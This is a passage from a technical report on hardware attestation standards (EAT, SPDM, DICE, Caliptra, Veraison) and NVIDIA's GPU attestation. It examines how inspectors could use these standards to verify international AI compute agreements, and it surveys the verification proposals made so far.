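No EAT profile specifically for AI accelerators appears to have been published as a standard. The Device Assignment Token is the closest in the IETF, because it names GPUs among the devices it covers, though it treats a GPU much like a network adapter. Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the working group to decide whether to adopt the token by 11 September, and the group had adopted it by 25 September. The Open Compute Project's profile also covers accelerators, along with other data-centre chips. NVIDIA issues attestation results as tokens.

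For AI workloads, RFC 9711 has no claim for how much computation a card has done, which model it is running or how many accelerators are working together. A measurements claim could contain the hash of a model file, but the inspectorate would need a separate convention to recognise it as one. In October 2026, individual contributors were asking the IETF mailing list to review proposals on the identity of AI agents and on how agents delegate tasks. Those proposals concern software agents, and the contributor who submitted the identity proposal called it experimental and asked for review, not adoption.

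The parties to an agreement could write their own profile. Lundblade and colleagues point out that this is fairly easy and cheap, because a profile needs neither registration nor publication on the standards track. For inspections, it could require:

- CBOR encoding, public-key signatures and a list of algorithms that every inspectorate must accept
- space for one nonce from each participating state
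- the device identifier, manufacturer, model, debug state and measurements in every token
- one format for measurements, with public documentation of what each one covers
- a separately signed token from each card in a server
- rejection of any token with a claim the inspectorate does not recognise

The last rule reverses EAT's default, which RFC 9711 allows a profile to do. It would stop a maker from hiding an important condition in an unfamiliar claim, but it would also make a harmless new claim look like a failure until the parties updated the profile. Chipmakers would have to build all of this into their firmware, but they have little commercial reason to support nonces from several governments.

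## NVIDIA's GPU attestation: the standards in a shipped AI chip

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which cloud companies rent out, already combine several of these standards. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the main chip on an accelerator card. NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation for confidential computing with its Hopper generation, so that a cloud customer could check a GPU before giving it private data or a valuable model. The customer controls the virtual machine that uses the GPU and treats the cloud company as a possible attacker. In an inspection, however, the operator under suspicion would control both the virtual machine and the building.

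NVIDIA publishes the source code of its verifier, but most of the GPU's firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how the H100, a Hopper GPU, attests. They did this partly by intercepting messages between the chip and NVIDIA's driver, the software a computer uses to control the GPU.

### The device key and its certificates

The factory burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on each H100. Each time the GPU starts, it combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports. This is essentially the DICE method, and NVIDIA calls the first replaceable program "first mutable code", the old DICE term for layer 0.

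Because the device key does not depend on firmware, an inspectorate could record the public half at installation and still recognise the GPU after a firmware update, as it could with a device that uses Google's DICE profile.

Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver |
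| Model | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it because a tampered driver could supply a false root certificate along with other false certificates.

It is unclear which part of the chip produces the report. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk named one internal processor and NVIDIA's patents named another. They think the difference does not matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but a state that wanted to review the design would need to know which processor it is.

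### The report and its 64 measurements

NVIDIA's attestation report is an SPDM 1.1 measurement response, so its outer format is standard. The *Command Reference* for NVIDIA's current verification tool includes a shortened example of a Hopper GPU's evidence. The decoded example begins with the bytes 11, E0 and 01, which in SPDM stand for version 1.1, a request for measurements and a request for a signature. The evidence file therefore seems to contain the Requester's message as well as the GPU's response.

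This is useful for inspections because the checker's nonce is in the request. In SPDM 1.1, unlike later versions, the signature does not cover the negotiation messages, so a second state could verify the signature using only this file and the certificates. But an agreement that required SPDM 1.2 or later, for better compatibility with DICE, would exclude GPUs that attest this way.

The H100's report contains 64 measurement records. Gu and colleagues describe each as a hash of a component, such as firmware or configuration, with fields for its format and size. A separate block, in NVIDIA's own layout, gives the driver and firmware versions.

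NVIDIA does not appear to have published what each of the 64 records refers to, and its manifests give the entries only generic names. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, names three kinds of content:

- the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the card
- the chip's fuses
- other firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at start-up

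The developer who asked the question had modified NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The "driver" measurements are of GPU firmware that comes with the driver. An inspectorate that took the name literally would wrongly believe it had measured the kernel driver itself.

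The server's main processor has to cover the kernel driver in a separate attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* includes such a check because the driver sets up the SPDM session with the GPU.

NVIDIA is more open about its network adapters than about its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists 51 numbered measurements in its newest table for the ConnectX-9 adapter. It describes 20 of them and marks the other 31 as reserved. Number 11, for example, is a hash of the network firmware, and number 14 shows whether anyone has used a debugging token since the last reset. Two others should repeat hashes from the adapter's certificates, so a verifier can compare them. A similar table for GPUs would greatly improve semantic interoperability without changing the chips.

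Without such a table, a failure is hard to interpret. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) describes an H100 in Google's cloud that failed attestation after its virtual machine rebooted. The signature, certificate, nonce and version checks all succeeded, and only measurement 9 differed from the manifest. The unexpected value was the same on 19 February and 2 March. More reboots did not help, but fully stopping and starting the machine did.

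The verifier's output listed the source of measurement 9 only as "Firmware", so lripoll96 had to ask what it was. An inspectorate with the same result could report that a genuine GPU had an unexpected firmware measurement, but could not tell whether tampering or a fault in the reboot process caused it.

### Reference manifests and revocation

NVIDIA generates reference manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and distributes them from a central server. The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to find the matching driver and VBIOS manifests. Each manifest lists acceptable values and has a signature and its own certificate chain.

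According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, the manifests for all drivers and VBIOS versions for Hopper GPUs and the next generation, Blackwell, use the Trusted Computing Group's XML format, SWID. NVIDIA's network devices instead use CoRIM files based on version 6 of the IETF's draft, which has since reached version 12. An inspectorate that wanted to check both a GPU and the network adapter next to it would therefore need software for both formats.

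The verifier also checks that no measurement number is "active" in both the driver and VBIOS manifests. This suggests that some of the 64 records may be inactive, and the verifier would not compare those with anything. Inspectors should check the manifests to see which records the verifier compares.

Legitimate repairs have caused genuine GPUs to fail attestation. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently switches off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the measurements. Five driver versions did not recognise the new values as valid. NVIDIA advises operators to upgrade to version 550.127.05 or later and says these failures are not security breaches. Under an agreement, a changed hardware measurement could easily look like tampering, and the inspectorate would be relying on NVIDIA's explanation.

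Before it requests the report, the verifier checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the GPU's certificates. It queries NVIDIA's server using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), an internet standard, and each response should include the nonce from the query. The verifier checks the manifests' certificates the same way.

NVIDIA can also place a certificate "on hold", a revocation it can later lift. When a certificate is on hold, the verifier adds a warning to its result, and the parties would need a common rule for such warnings.

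### The resulting token

NVIDIA returns results as a "detached EAT bundle" under RFC 9711, the EAT standard. The bundle contains one JSON token with the overall verdict and another with the details for each device.

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for a GPU. Eight have general names, most of them from EAT, and include the nonce, the device's unique identifier, the model and the debug state. The other 23 have names that begin with "x-nvidia" and include the driver and VBIOS versions and the results of individual checks, such as whether the report's signature was valid.

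Software written only for EAT could parse the token but could not interpret most of it. The list also has no "eat_profile" claim to identify which rules apply. NVIDIA documents only two of EAT's five debug states, "enabled" and "disabled", so a token cannot show whether debugging is off permanently or temporarily.

In lripoll96's output, the debug and secure-boot claims were both empty, apparently because of a known fault. A sample policy in NVIDIA's documentation requires secure boot to be enabled and debugging disabled. It would reject any token with these two claims empty, even if every measurement matched.

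The documented claims do not include the hashes that matched, so an inspectorate should keep the original evidence file for later rechecks.

The evidence covers the GPU's identity, its firmware and, less directly, its mode. NVIDIA (2025) warns that a GPU started in its developer-tools mode will fail attestation, but no claim on the version 3.0 list indicates whether confidential-computing mode is on. If an agreement required that mode, NVIDIA would have to document how the evidence shows it. The attestation report does not record the work the GPU has done.

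| Part of the process | Format | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | DICE-style derivation | Known method, with unpublished details |
| Certificates | X.509 | Standard format with NVIDIA's own hierarchy |
| Report | SPDM 1.1 | Standard |
| Version data in the report | NVIDIA's own layout | Proprietary |
| Meaning of each measurement | No public list found | Proprietary |
| Reference manifests | SWID | Standard |
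| Revocation | OCSP | Standard |
| Result | EAT bundle | Standard, with many NVIDIA claims |

### The local verifier and the remote service

NVIDIA offers two tools for appraising this evidence, a local verifier in an open-source toolkit that anyone can run and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which NVIDIA runs itself.

| | Local verifier | Remote service |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | Whoever runs the code | NVIDIA |
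| Who receives the full evidence | Whoever runs the code | NVIDIA |
| Who signs the result | Whoever runs the code | NVIDIA |
| What it needs from NVIDIA | Root certificates, manifests and certificate status | The same, and the service itself |

NVIDIA runs the remote service in a protected environment that can itself attest, but the verdict would still depend on NVIDIA's software and keys.

A local verifier makes the comparison locally but still relies on NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows it using them for manifests and certificate status. Intel, whose own attestation service can use a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, notes the same dependence. It says local verification makes attestation depend less on NVIDIA's remote service being available at that moment.

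An inspectorate could reduce its dependence further, because NVIDIA's tool can save evidence to a file and check it later:

1. The inspectorate sends the operator a 32-byte nonce.
2. The operator runs the tool on the server, collects the GPU's evidence with that nonce and returns the file.
3. The inspectorate runs the local verifier on its own computer, supplying the file, the nonce and its own policy.
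4. The verifier reads the manifests from the inspectorate's archive, an option that NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* includes.

NVIDIA has signed the manifests, so a saved copy is as good as the original. A saved response doesn't work for checking revocation, because it would not contain the new nonce and could not show that a certificate was still valid.

| Question | Can the inspectorate answer it without further help from NVIDIA? |
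|---|---|
| Did the attestation key sign these measurements with our nonce? | Yes |
| Do the certificates lead to NVIDIA's root? | Yes, with a saved root certificate |
| Do the compared measurements match the approved values? | Yes, with saved manifests |
| Has NVIDIA revoked a certificate since our last check? | No |
| What does measurement 9 cover? | No, unless NVIDIA publishes a list |
| Is the approved firmware harmless? | No, because most of its source code is closed |
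| Did anyone keep a copy of the device key? | No |

NVIDIA also sets the terms of access to its servers. It announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require an account key for the manifest, revocation and remote verification services, and would sharply limit requests without one. According to NVIDIA, anyone can still list manifest names without a key.

According to the licence summary in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, users without an enterprise licence may use the services only to develop a confidential-computing service. An arms-control inspection may not qualify. The parties would want a written guarantee of access from NVIDIA, and probably also one from the US government, which might otherwise order the company to close an inspectorate's account.

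### From Hopper to Blackwell

The attestation formats seem to have changed little between Hopper and Blackwell. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA announced that confidential computing was generally available on the Blackwell B200, at first with only one GPU per virtual machine. Its *User Guide* now also covers virtual machines with several Blackwell GPUs.

The larger changes are in how the GPU protects data. Hopper GPUs that shared a virtual machine did not encrypt the traffic on the direct links between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts it. The encryption protects a customer's data but gives an inspectorate no more information about the firmware.

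The same study says the GPU withholds its session keys until attestation succeeds. This does not necessarily stop a GPU with unapproved firmware from working. According to NVIDIA, a successful attestation does not automatically make the GPU ready, and the user or the software that manages the server has to set the ready state. In a data centre under inspection, the operator would normally control both, so this mechanism would not enforce an agreement.

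Some of what is known about the H100 may not apply to Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver code that Blackwell can start one of its internal processors in a different way, and their count of 64 measurements is for the H100. NVIDIA's documentation has not fully caught up either. It still describes one claim as confirming that the GPU is an Ampere or Hopper model, although the same tools support Blackwell. (Ampere is the generation before Hopper.)

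NVIDIA's change to its verification software may matter more for inspections. A new C++ toolkit replaces the older Python tools and can also attest supported GPUs outside confidential-computing mode. An agreement could therefore require attestation without requiring operators to run every workload in that mode, where some software features are unavailable.

NVIDIA's attestation also covers the H800 and H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The August 2025 release notes list minimum firmware versions for both chips. A Chinese operator could therefore produce the same kind of evidence as an American one, although NVIDIA would still be the Endorser for both operators.

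### Other makers' accelerators

An inspectorate cannot assume that AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips attest in the same way, and documents about related products can be misleading:

- **AMD.** NVIDIA's release notes name AMD's SEV-SNP as one of the technologies that can protect the virtual machine using an NVIDIA GPU. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's server processors, so this support does not show that AMD's Instinct accelerators can attest.
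- **Google.** Google Cloud's instructions for GPU attestation are for the NVIDIA GPUs it rents out, and they use NVIDIA's software. They cannot be used to check a TPU, Google's own AI chip.
- **Huawei.** The company's DMTF membership does not show that its Ascend chips support SPDM.

For each of these chips, the inspectorate would need the same materials it needs from NVIDIA: a root certificate, a description of the report, a list of what each measurement covers, signed reference values and a way to check for revoked certificates.

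## Caliptra and Veraison: an open root of trust and an open verifier

An inspectorate can't read the design of the root of trust in an NVIDIA GPU, so it has to accept NVIDIA's account of how the chip makes its keys. Caliptra is a root of trust with a published design that any chipmaker can build into its chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022 (Bryankel, *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft blog, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, now maintains the code.

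Anyone may use Caliptra's design or contribute to it. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote in a committee of the four founding companies, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). All four companies are American, so a Chinese chipmaker could copy the design and the Chinese government could study every line of it, but neither would have a vote on the next version.

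Caliptra's newest release is 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025, and version 2.2 is in development. The 2.1 specification still has the label "Version 0.1" and contains unfinished notes. The hardware, boot code and firmware have separate version numbers, so an agreement would have to name all three. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists which combinations work together.

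### What the project publishes

Engineers describe a digital circuit in source code called *RTL*, which software converts into the logic gates on the chip. Caliptra's RTL is public, along with its read-only boot code, firmware and tests. The design has 1,640,145 gates. Nearly a third of them are in the accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, according to *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025). Caliptra would be a very small part of a large AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors.

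Caliptra has two modes. In *passive mode*, the chip starts under its maker's own code, and Caliptra stores and signs measurements. *Subsystem mode*, introduced in version 2.0, adds a second small processor called the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU). In this mode, Caliptra also checks the chip's other firmware before it runs.

### Keys, measurements and debugging

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification, follows DICE, in which each layer's key depends on the code before it. The chain has five levels below the chipmaker's own certificates:

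| Key | What it adds to the level above | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The chip's factory secret (UDS) | The chipmaker |
| LDevID | Extra secret values added after manufacture | IDevID |
| First-firmware alias | Hash of the first firmware, debug state and owner's key | LDevID |
| Runtime alias | Hash of the main Caliptra firmware | First-firmware alias |
| DPE | An identity for other parts of the chip | Runtime alias |

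The IDevID does not depend on firmware, so an inspectorate could record it once and recognise the chip after any update. Caliptra's certificates use both ECDSA P-384 and the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-87.

Unlike basic DICE, the LDevID offers a partial defence against a copied UDS. Each chip has two blank 16-byte slots in write-once fuses. When the owner fills a slot, the LDevID changes at the next reset. Someone who copied the UDS at the factory can still compute the IDevID, but not the new LDevID.

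Inspectors could use this at installation by having both slots filled in their presence, reading the LDevID from the card and accepting only that key afterwards. If one slot were left empty, the operator could fill it later and make a genuine card look unknown. The inspectors would need a direct connection to the card, because a thief with the UDS could otherwise offer a forged LDevID with a valid IDevID signature. Who chooses the secret value also matters. The command in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* contains only a slot number and an authorisation code, which suggests that the chip generates the value itself.

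This does not protect against someone who reads the fuses after the inspectors leave. The command is also optional, so some Caliptra chips may lack it.

Caliptra receives measurements of the rest of the chip from the chipmaker's firmware. Each piece of that firmware hashes the next piece and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it. Caliptra's boot code accepts at most eight of these measurements before its main firmware is running. If the chip sends more, it must turn attestation off until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

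Caliptra protects the measurements it stores, but it cannot check whether they were accurate when it received them. CHIPS Alliance's threat table includes a chip that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, and it lists no countermeasure. An inspectorate therefore has to examine the chipmaker's early boot code as well as Caliptra.

Caliptra controls debugging more tightly than the basic DICE rules, which let software open the debug port after the chip has computed its real keys. Before its own debug port opens, Caliptra erases its secrets and replaces the UDS with a publicly known debug value, so the card can't sign with its real keys until a full restart. But the chipmaker has to connect the chip's debug controls to Caliptra correctly, so that debugging anywhere on the chip puts Caliptra into this state.

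### What Caliptra offers over SPDM

The SPDM exchange runs outside Caliptra's core. In passive mode, another processor on the chip acts as the Responder and requests signatures from Caliptra. In subsystem mode, the MCU does this with an SPDM library that the project supplies.

OpenPRoT has built on a copy of that library. According to OpenPRoT's status page, the copy answers requests for certificates, challenges and measurements in SPDM 1.0 to 1.3, but it does not support secure sessions and can sign only with ECDSA P-384. A chip that used it would have post-quantum certificates but could not sign its measurements with a post-quantum algorithm.

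Caliptra seems unlikely to support Chinese algorithms, because its threat model assumes that any algorithm not approved by NIST, the US standards agency, provides no security. A Chinese inspectorate would have to accept NIST-approved algorithms to check a Caliptra chip.

Two Caliptra chips may also report in different ways. Besides SPDM measurements, a chip may support an optional command that returns evidence as either an Open Compute Project token or a signed list of measurement registers.

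A newer feature could help a joint inspection authority install its own certificates. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification in which a chip creates a key and signs a certificate request that ties the key to the chip's identity and measured state. The feature currently relies on vendor-defined SPDM messages, which Cremers and colleagues warned could invalidate their security proofs. Its developers expect SPDM 1.5 to include it.

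### Which chips contain it

Public announcements name several products:

- ASPEED's AST2700, a server management chip, includes Caliptra, according to ServeTheHome.
- Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its own platform-security chips.
- ScaleFlux's FC6116, a controller for solid-state drives, complies with Caliptra 2.0. StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) reported that selected customers would get samples in the last quarter of 2026.

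None of these is an AI accelerator. Google told Dark Reading that it was integrating Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to add it to theirs, including GPUs, but it didn't announce a particular accelerator in that statement.

The management chip may still be useful in an inspection, because the operator's management controller collects the evidence from the cards. A controller with Caliptra could attest to its own firmware first.

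### What an inspectorate can do with an open design

Two rival states can each have their own engineers read Caliptra's code without asking a chipmaker for access. The engineers can also run it, because the project provides software emulators, a simulator for the RTL, and a version for FPGAs, which are chips with reprogrammable circuits. Each state could try attacks on its own copy and rerun the published tests.

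CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* warns that a lock protecting the chipmaker's key hashes can still be changed after the boot code has finished, so the later firmware has to be trusted not to change it. A closed design would hide this kind of detail. An inspectorate that knew about it would review the later firmware more carefully.

The states could also rebuild the firmware and compare hashes. The MCU firmware comes with tools for repeatable builds. For Caliptra's main firmware, the runtime alias certificate contains a single SHA-384 hash to compare. The first-firmware certificate is harder to check because it contains two hashes. The first covers the code, and the second covers nine settings, including the debug lock and the hashes of the chipmaker's and owner's keys. Inspectors would need the exact value of every setting to recompute the second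 hash.

CHIPS Alliance wants chipmakers to use the core code unchanged, which would let one review cover many products. It intends the MCU firmware to be adapted, however, and each chipmaker supplies its own boot code for that processor and its own main firmware for the accelerator. Caliptra can report the main firmware's hash, but the source code may still be secret.

Caliptra could also restrict what runs. Its firmware needs two signatures, one from the chipmaker and one from the owner, and the certificate reports a hash of the owner's key. A joint commission could hold the owner's key, so that no new Caliptra firmware could start without the commission's signature. The parties would need to have the key's hash burned into the fuses. Otherwise, the operator could load firmware signed with a different owner key, and the certificate would reveal the new key only at the next check.

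### What the published files cannot show

A chipmaker could publish the genuine RTL and manufacture a different design. It could also build Caliptra faithfully and surround it with circuits that feed it false measurements. The specification does not cover the foundry's work, protections in the physical layout, analog parts or testing after manufacture. To compare finished chips with the design, a state would have to take samples apart and image their layers. This destroys the samples and cannot establish for certain whether the other chips match.

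The factory secret is no easier to check. CHIPS Alliance lets chipmakers create it inside the chip, outside the chip, or through a mixture of both. It leaves factory security to the chipmakers, but tells them to consider whether the people and machines involved could leak the secret or put the same one into several chips. The fuses hold the secret encrypted, but the decryption key is part of the hardware design and is the same across a whole class of chips. Anyone with that key and a copy of a chip's fuse contents could compute that chip's IDevID.

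The specification also does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip's package. That may be reasonable for a cloud company guarding its own data centre, but an inspected state could open its chips in private.

### Veraison

Veraison is open-source software for building a Verifier, and its licence lets any state copy, change and run it. As the Confidential Computing Consortium (2024) explains, it provides two pipelines, one for taking in reference material and one for checking evidence. Plug-ins adapt both to particular kinds of device. For the example card, the process would be:

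1. The chipmaker or the state loads a CoRIM file of endorsements and reference values, and a plug-in stores its contents in the form it needs.
2. Evidence arrives with a label for its format, and Veraison selects the matching plug-in.
3. The plug-in finds the right stored key, checks the signature and extracts the claims.
4. It compares the claims with the stored reference values.
5. Veraison applies any extra policy rules and signs a result on the common AR4SI scale.

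Every step up to the comparison depends on the plug-in, so the common result format hides a good deal of device-specific code. An inspectorate would have to review that code for each format.

Veraison listed six plug-ins in 2024:

| Evidence | Plug-ins |
|---|---|
| Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) | 2 |
| Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) | 1 |
| TPM security chips | 2 |
| RIoT, an early design compatible with DICE | 1 |

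None of the six plug-ins reads SPDM transcripts, concise evidence or NVIDIA's GPU reports, though the project may have added others since. The RIoT plug-in comes with a note that it "does not implement any specific DICE architecture", so it probably would not read the certificates of a current DICE card.

Different ways of packaging evidence led to separate plug-ins in Veraison, even where the underlying chip is standard. The TPM has long been an international standard, but Veraison has one plug-in for TPM evidence from the company EnactTrust and another for evidence from Parsec, a software layer over security hardware. Arm's CCA also has two plug-ins, one of them for Parsec.

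The six plug-ins can support more than six devices, because many products can produce the same PSA token, and a new one might need only its own keys and reference values. For new accelerators, one plug-in could serve every card that follows the Open Compute Project's profile, although each maker would still have to explain its measurements. A card with a private format would need its own plug-in, and each Veraison installation would have to include it. Changes to the framework can also require old plug-ins to be converted, and Veraison has a guide for doing this.

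### Interoperability tests

An SPDM test by Beihl (2026), in *[RFC] SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing* comes closest to an inspection. Beihl, an engineer at Microsoft, ran a full image of the server management software OpenBMC on an emulated management chip, with an emulated component answering as an SPDM 1.1 or 1.2 Responder. The 14 scenarios included a successful attestation, a component with the wrong key and components that did not respond. Beihl reported completing the whole flow, from finding the component to publishing the result through the Redfish management interface.

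The flow covered certificates and the challenge but had no separate measurement request, so it mainly tested identity. It used two emulated devices from one engineer's test setup and no physical hardware, which makes it much weaker evidence than a test between two companies' products that had not been tested together before.

NVIDIA uses Veraison's tools to make the CoRIM files that hold reference values for its network devices. Even so, as of July 2025, anyone who wanted to read those files with Veraison's command-line tool had to install a special compatibility version, because NVIDIA had based them on an early CoRIM draft and they no longer worked with the standard version.

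There appears to be no published test in which independent verifiers appraised the same accelerator's evidence and compared verdicts, or in which Veraison appraised evidence from a Caliptra chip. The parties to an agreement could run one fairly cheaply. They would collect evidence from sample cards in known states, including some that have altered firmware, have debugging on or replay an earlier answer, and check whether each Verifier gave the expected verdict.

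### Two states, one piece of evidence

Suppose states A and B each run their own copy of Veraison, with a plug-in for the example card, and both receive evidence from the same card. They can expect the same verdict only if all of these inputs match:

| Input | A mismatch that changes the verdict |
|---|---|
| Evidence | B's file lacks the request that contains the nonce, so B cannot check the signature |
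| Expected nonce | B expects its own nonce and rejects an answer to A's |
| Veraison and plug-in versions | On a replayed answer, A's corrected plug-in rejects it and B's old one accepts it |
| Trust anchors | B has not stored the chipmaker's root key |
| Reference values | B has a newer list that no longer includes the card's firmware |
| Endorsements | B lacks the certificate of a security test that both policies require |
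| Appraisal policy | A tolerates a known flaw until the next maintenance date |
| Time and revocation data | B checks after the chipmaker has revoked a certificate |

Most of these are files or settings, so the states could exchange a hash of each one before comparing verdicts. If B did not want to reveal its policy, it could still show that the other inputs matched.

The nonce needs more thought, because SPDM has room for only one and each state wants proof that the answer is fresh. They could build it together. A picks a random number *a* and B picks *b*, and the card receives

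nonce = SHA-256(*a* + *b*),

where + means joining end to end. The result is 32 bytes long, exactly the size SPDM requires. Each state can recompute it and confirm that its own number went in. Nobody could have known the nonce before both states revealed their numbers, so an old answer would fail for both of them. The card would need no changes.

If the verdicts still differed, the states could compare their work at an earlier stage. Under the IETF's CoRIM draft, a verifier checks the inputs and builds a record of accepted claims before it produces the results. If the two states' records were identical, the dispute would be about policy; otherwise, one state would have a different input or a software fault.

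Using the same inputs and software would also give both states the same faults. Two states running the version of Veraison that Sokolov tested would both have accepted a replayed TPM message. One state could instead write its own verifier from the published formats. That would probably cause some false disagreements at first, but each would point to a fault in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the format.

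## Proposals to verify AI agreements: what the standards supply and what they lack

Researchers who design verification for AI agreements usually want evidence of which chip is on a card, which firmware it runs, and what it computed, for example whether it trained a new model or only ran an approved one. Attestation is one component of their designs, and the researchers disagree about how much should depend on it.

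They also use different vocabulary from the standards, calling the inspected state the "Prover" and the whole inspecting party the "Verifier". In RATS, a Verifier only appraises Evidence, so a treaty that borrowed from both literatures would have to define "Verifier".

### What the proposals ask of attestation

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement would have to cover. They conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Much of their design depends on remote attestation, which they use to establish what code a machine is running and as the basis for confidential tests of AI models. They expect robust results only if nobody has violated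 the root of trust, which they identify as the private key inside the chip.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips (network taps)
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

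Each complete layer is meant to detect violations without the others. Only the first relies on the inspected state's chips to produce accurate evidence about themselves, so the inspecting state would have other ways to detect violations if attestation failed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has published two relevant reports. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider chips that attest to their location by answering distant servers quickly. They see protecting the chip's private key as the main difficulty, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They point out that states can often replace such technology with more access, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. In a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term,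 Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to avoid relying on the chips' attestation altogether.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, fall between these positions. A secure processor beside the AI chip monitors or restricts what the chip does, and a case encloses both and might destroy the chip if someone opened it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The secure processor would be the device that needs a trustworthy identity, so it is a natural place to use DICE and SPDM.

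The proposals rarely refer to the standards by name. Harack and colleagues mention DICE in a footnote about registering chips, but they don't mention RATS or SPDM in their account of remote attestation. Baker and colleagues discuss secure boot and firmware attestation without naming any of the three. Cankaya criticises hardware attestation as a whole, and Scher and Thiergart's summary describes location attestation only by its function. Engineers building these designs would therefore have to work out which existing messages and formats to use.

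### Three places to start

One option is to build on the attestation already in AI chips. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to improve it, because cloud customers want their data protected. Some governments have also tried it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run AI safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. The best technical argument for this option is that a chip has direct access to the code and data it processes, while outside sensors leave room for error because they can only infer what happened. The main open question is whether a security feature designed for customers who rent GPUs, such as banks, can withstand a state that owns the building where the chips are kept.

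In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also wants to use existing attestation but gives priority to standards. He describes the current technology as a patchwork covering individual processors, GPUs and network chips. He proposes extending it to a whole data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters. He argues that governments cannot require such a system, or make agreements about it, until precise standards define it. SPDM illustrates his point, because a card can conform to the standard without signing its measurements.

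*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a research project that Aarne mentored, examined what such standards would have to add. It compared 84 standards from 19 organisations, including the RATS architecture, EAT, CoRIM, SPDM and Caliptra, with a list of verification tasks. None of the standards specified tamper-evident records of what a server had done, a format for committing to such records with hashes, or rules for checking a random sample of them.

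The survey's findings are preliminary, because AI tools found and rated the standards, with a person checking their output. Its figure of 14% for standards that apply to GPUs is also too low, because Ruiloba Portilla put standards that suit any kind of chip in a separate category. That category includes SPDM and EAT, which NVIDIA's GPUs already use.

Writing standards first would take time. EAT was published more than two years after the RATS architecture, and CoRIM is still a draft. A standard for workload records might take as long, and its drafters would have little practical experience to draw on.

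Cankaya argues for equipment that the inspected state's suppliers did not make. Each state would use its own hardware to check the other's:

1. Network taps on the links into and out of a group of servers hash all the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and both states store them.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into an isolated computer room inside its own data centre.
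4. At least three small computer clusters in the room repeat the computation. One is trusted by each state and one by a third party, and their parts come from different supply chains.
5. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If the operator cannot produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check.

Each state only has to inspect simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters that send both states a copy of the same signal, and doesn't have to trust a chip made by the other. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and to take weeks or months to install. A new generation of AI chips with better attestation would take years.

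Nobody has built the whole system. One component, a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, exists as a reprogrammed commercial switch, but not yet in the simpler hardwired form that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. The design also depends on constant guarding of the building, because the taps would miss traffic on any unmonitored cable that staff connected. Unlike attestation, the design checks whether a server's outputs match the declared work, so firmware matters only if it changes those outputs. An agreement that specified approved firmware would still need some way to measure the firmware.

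The three positions differ mainly in how much protection they expect from a single mechanism. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography for an opponent who wants to cheat without being caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

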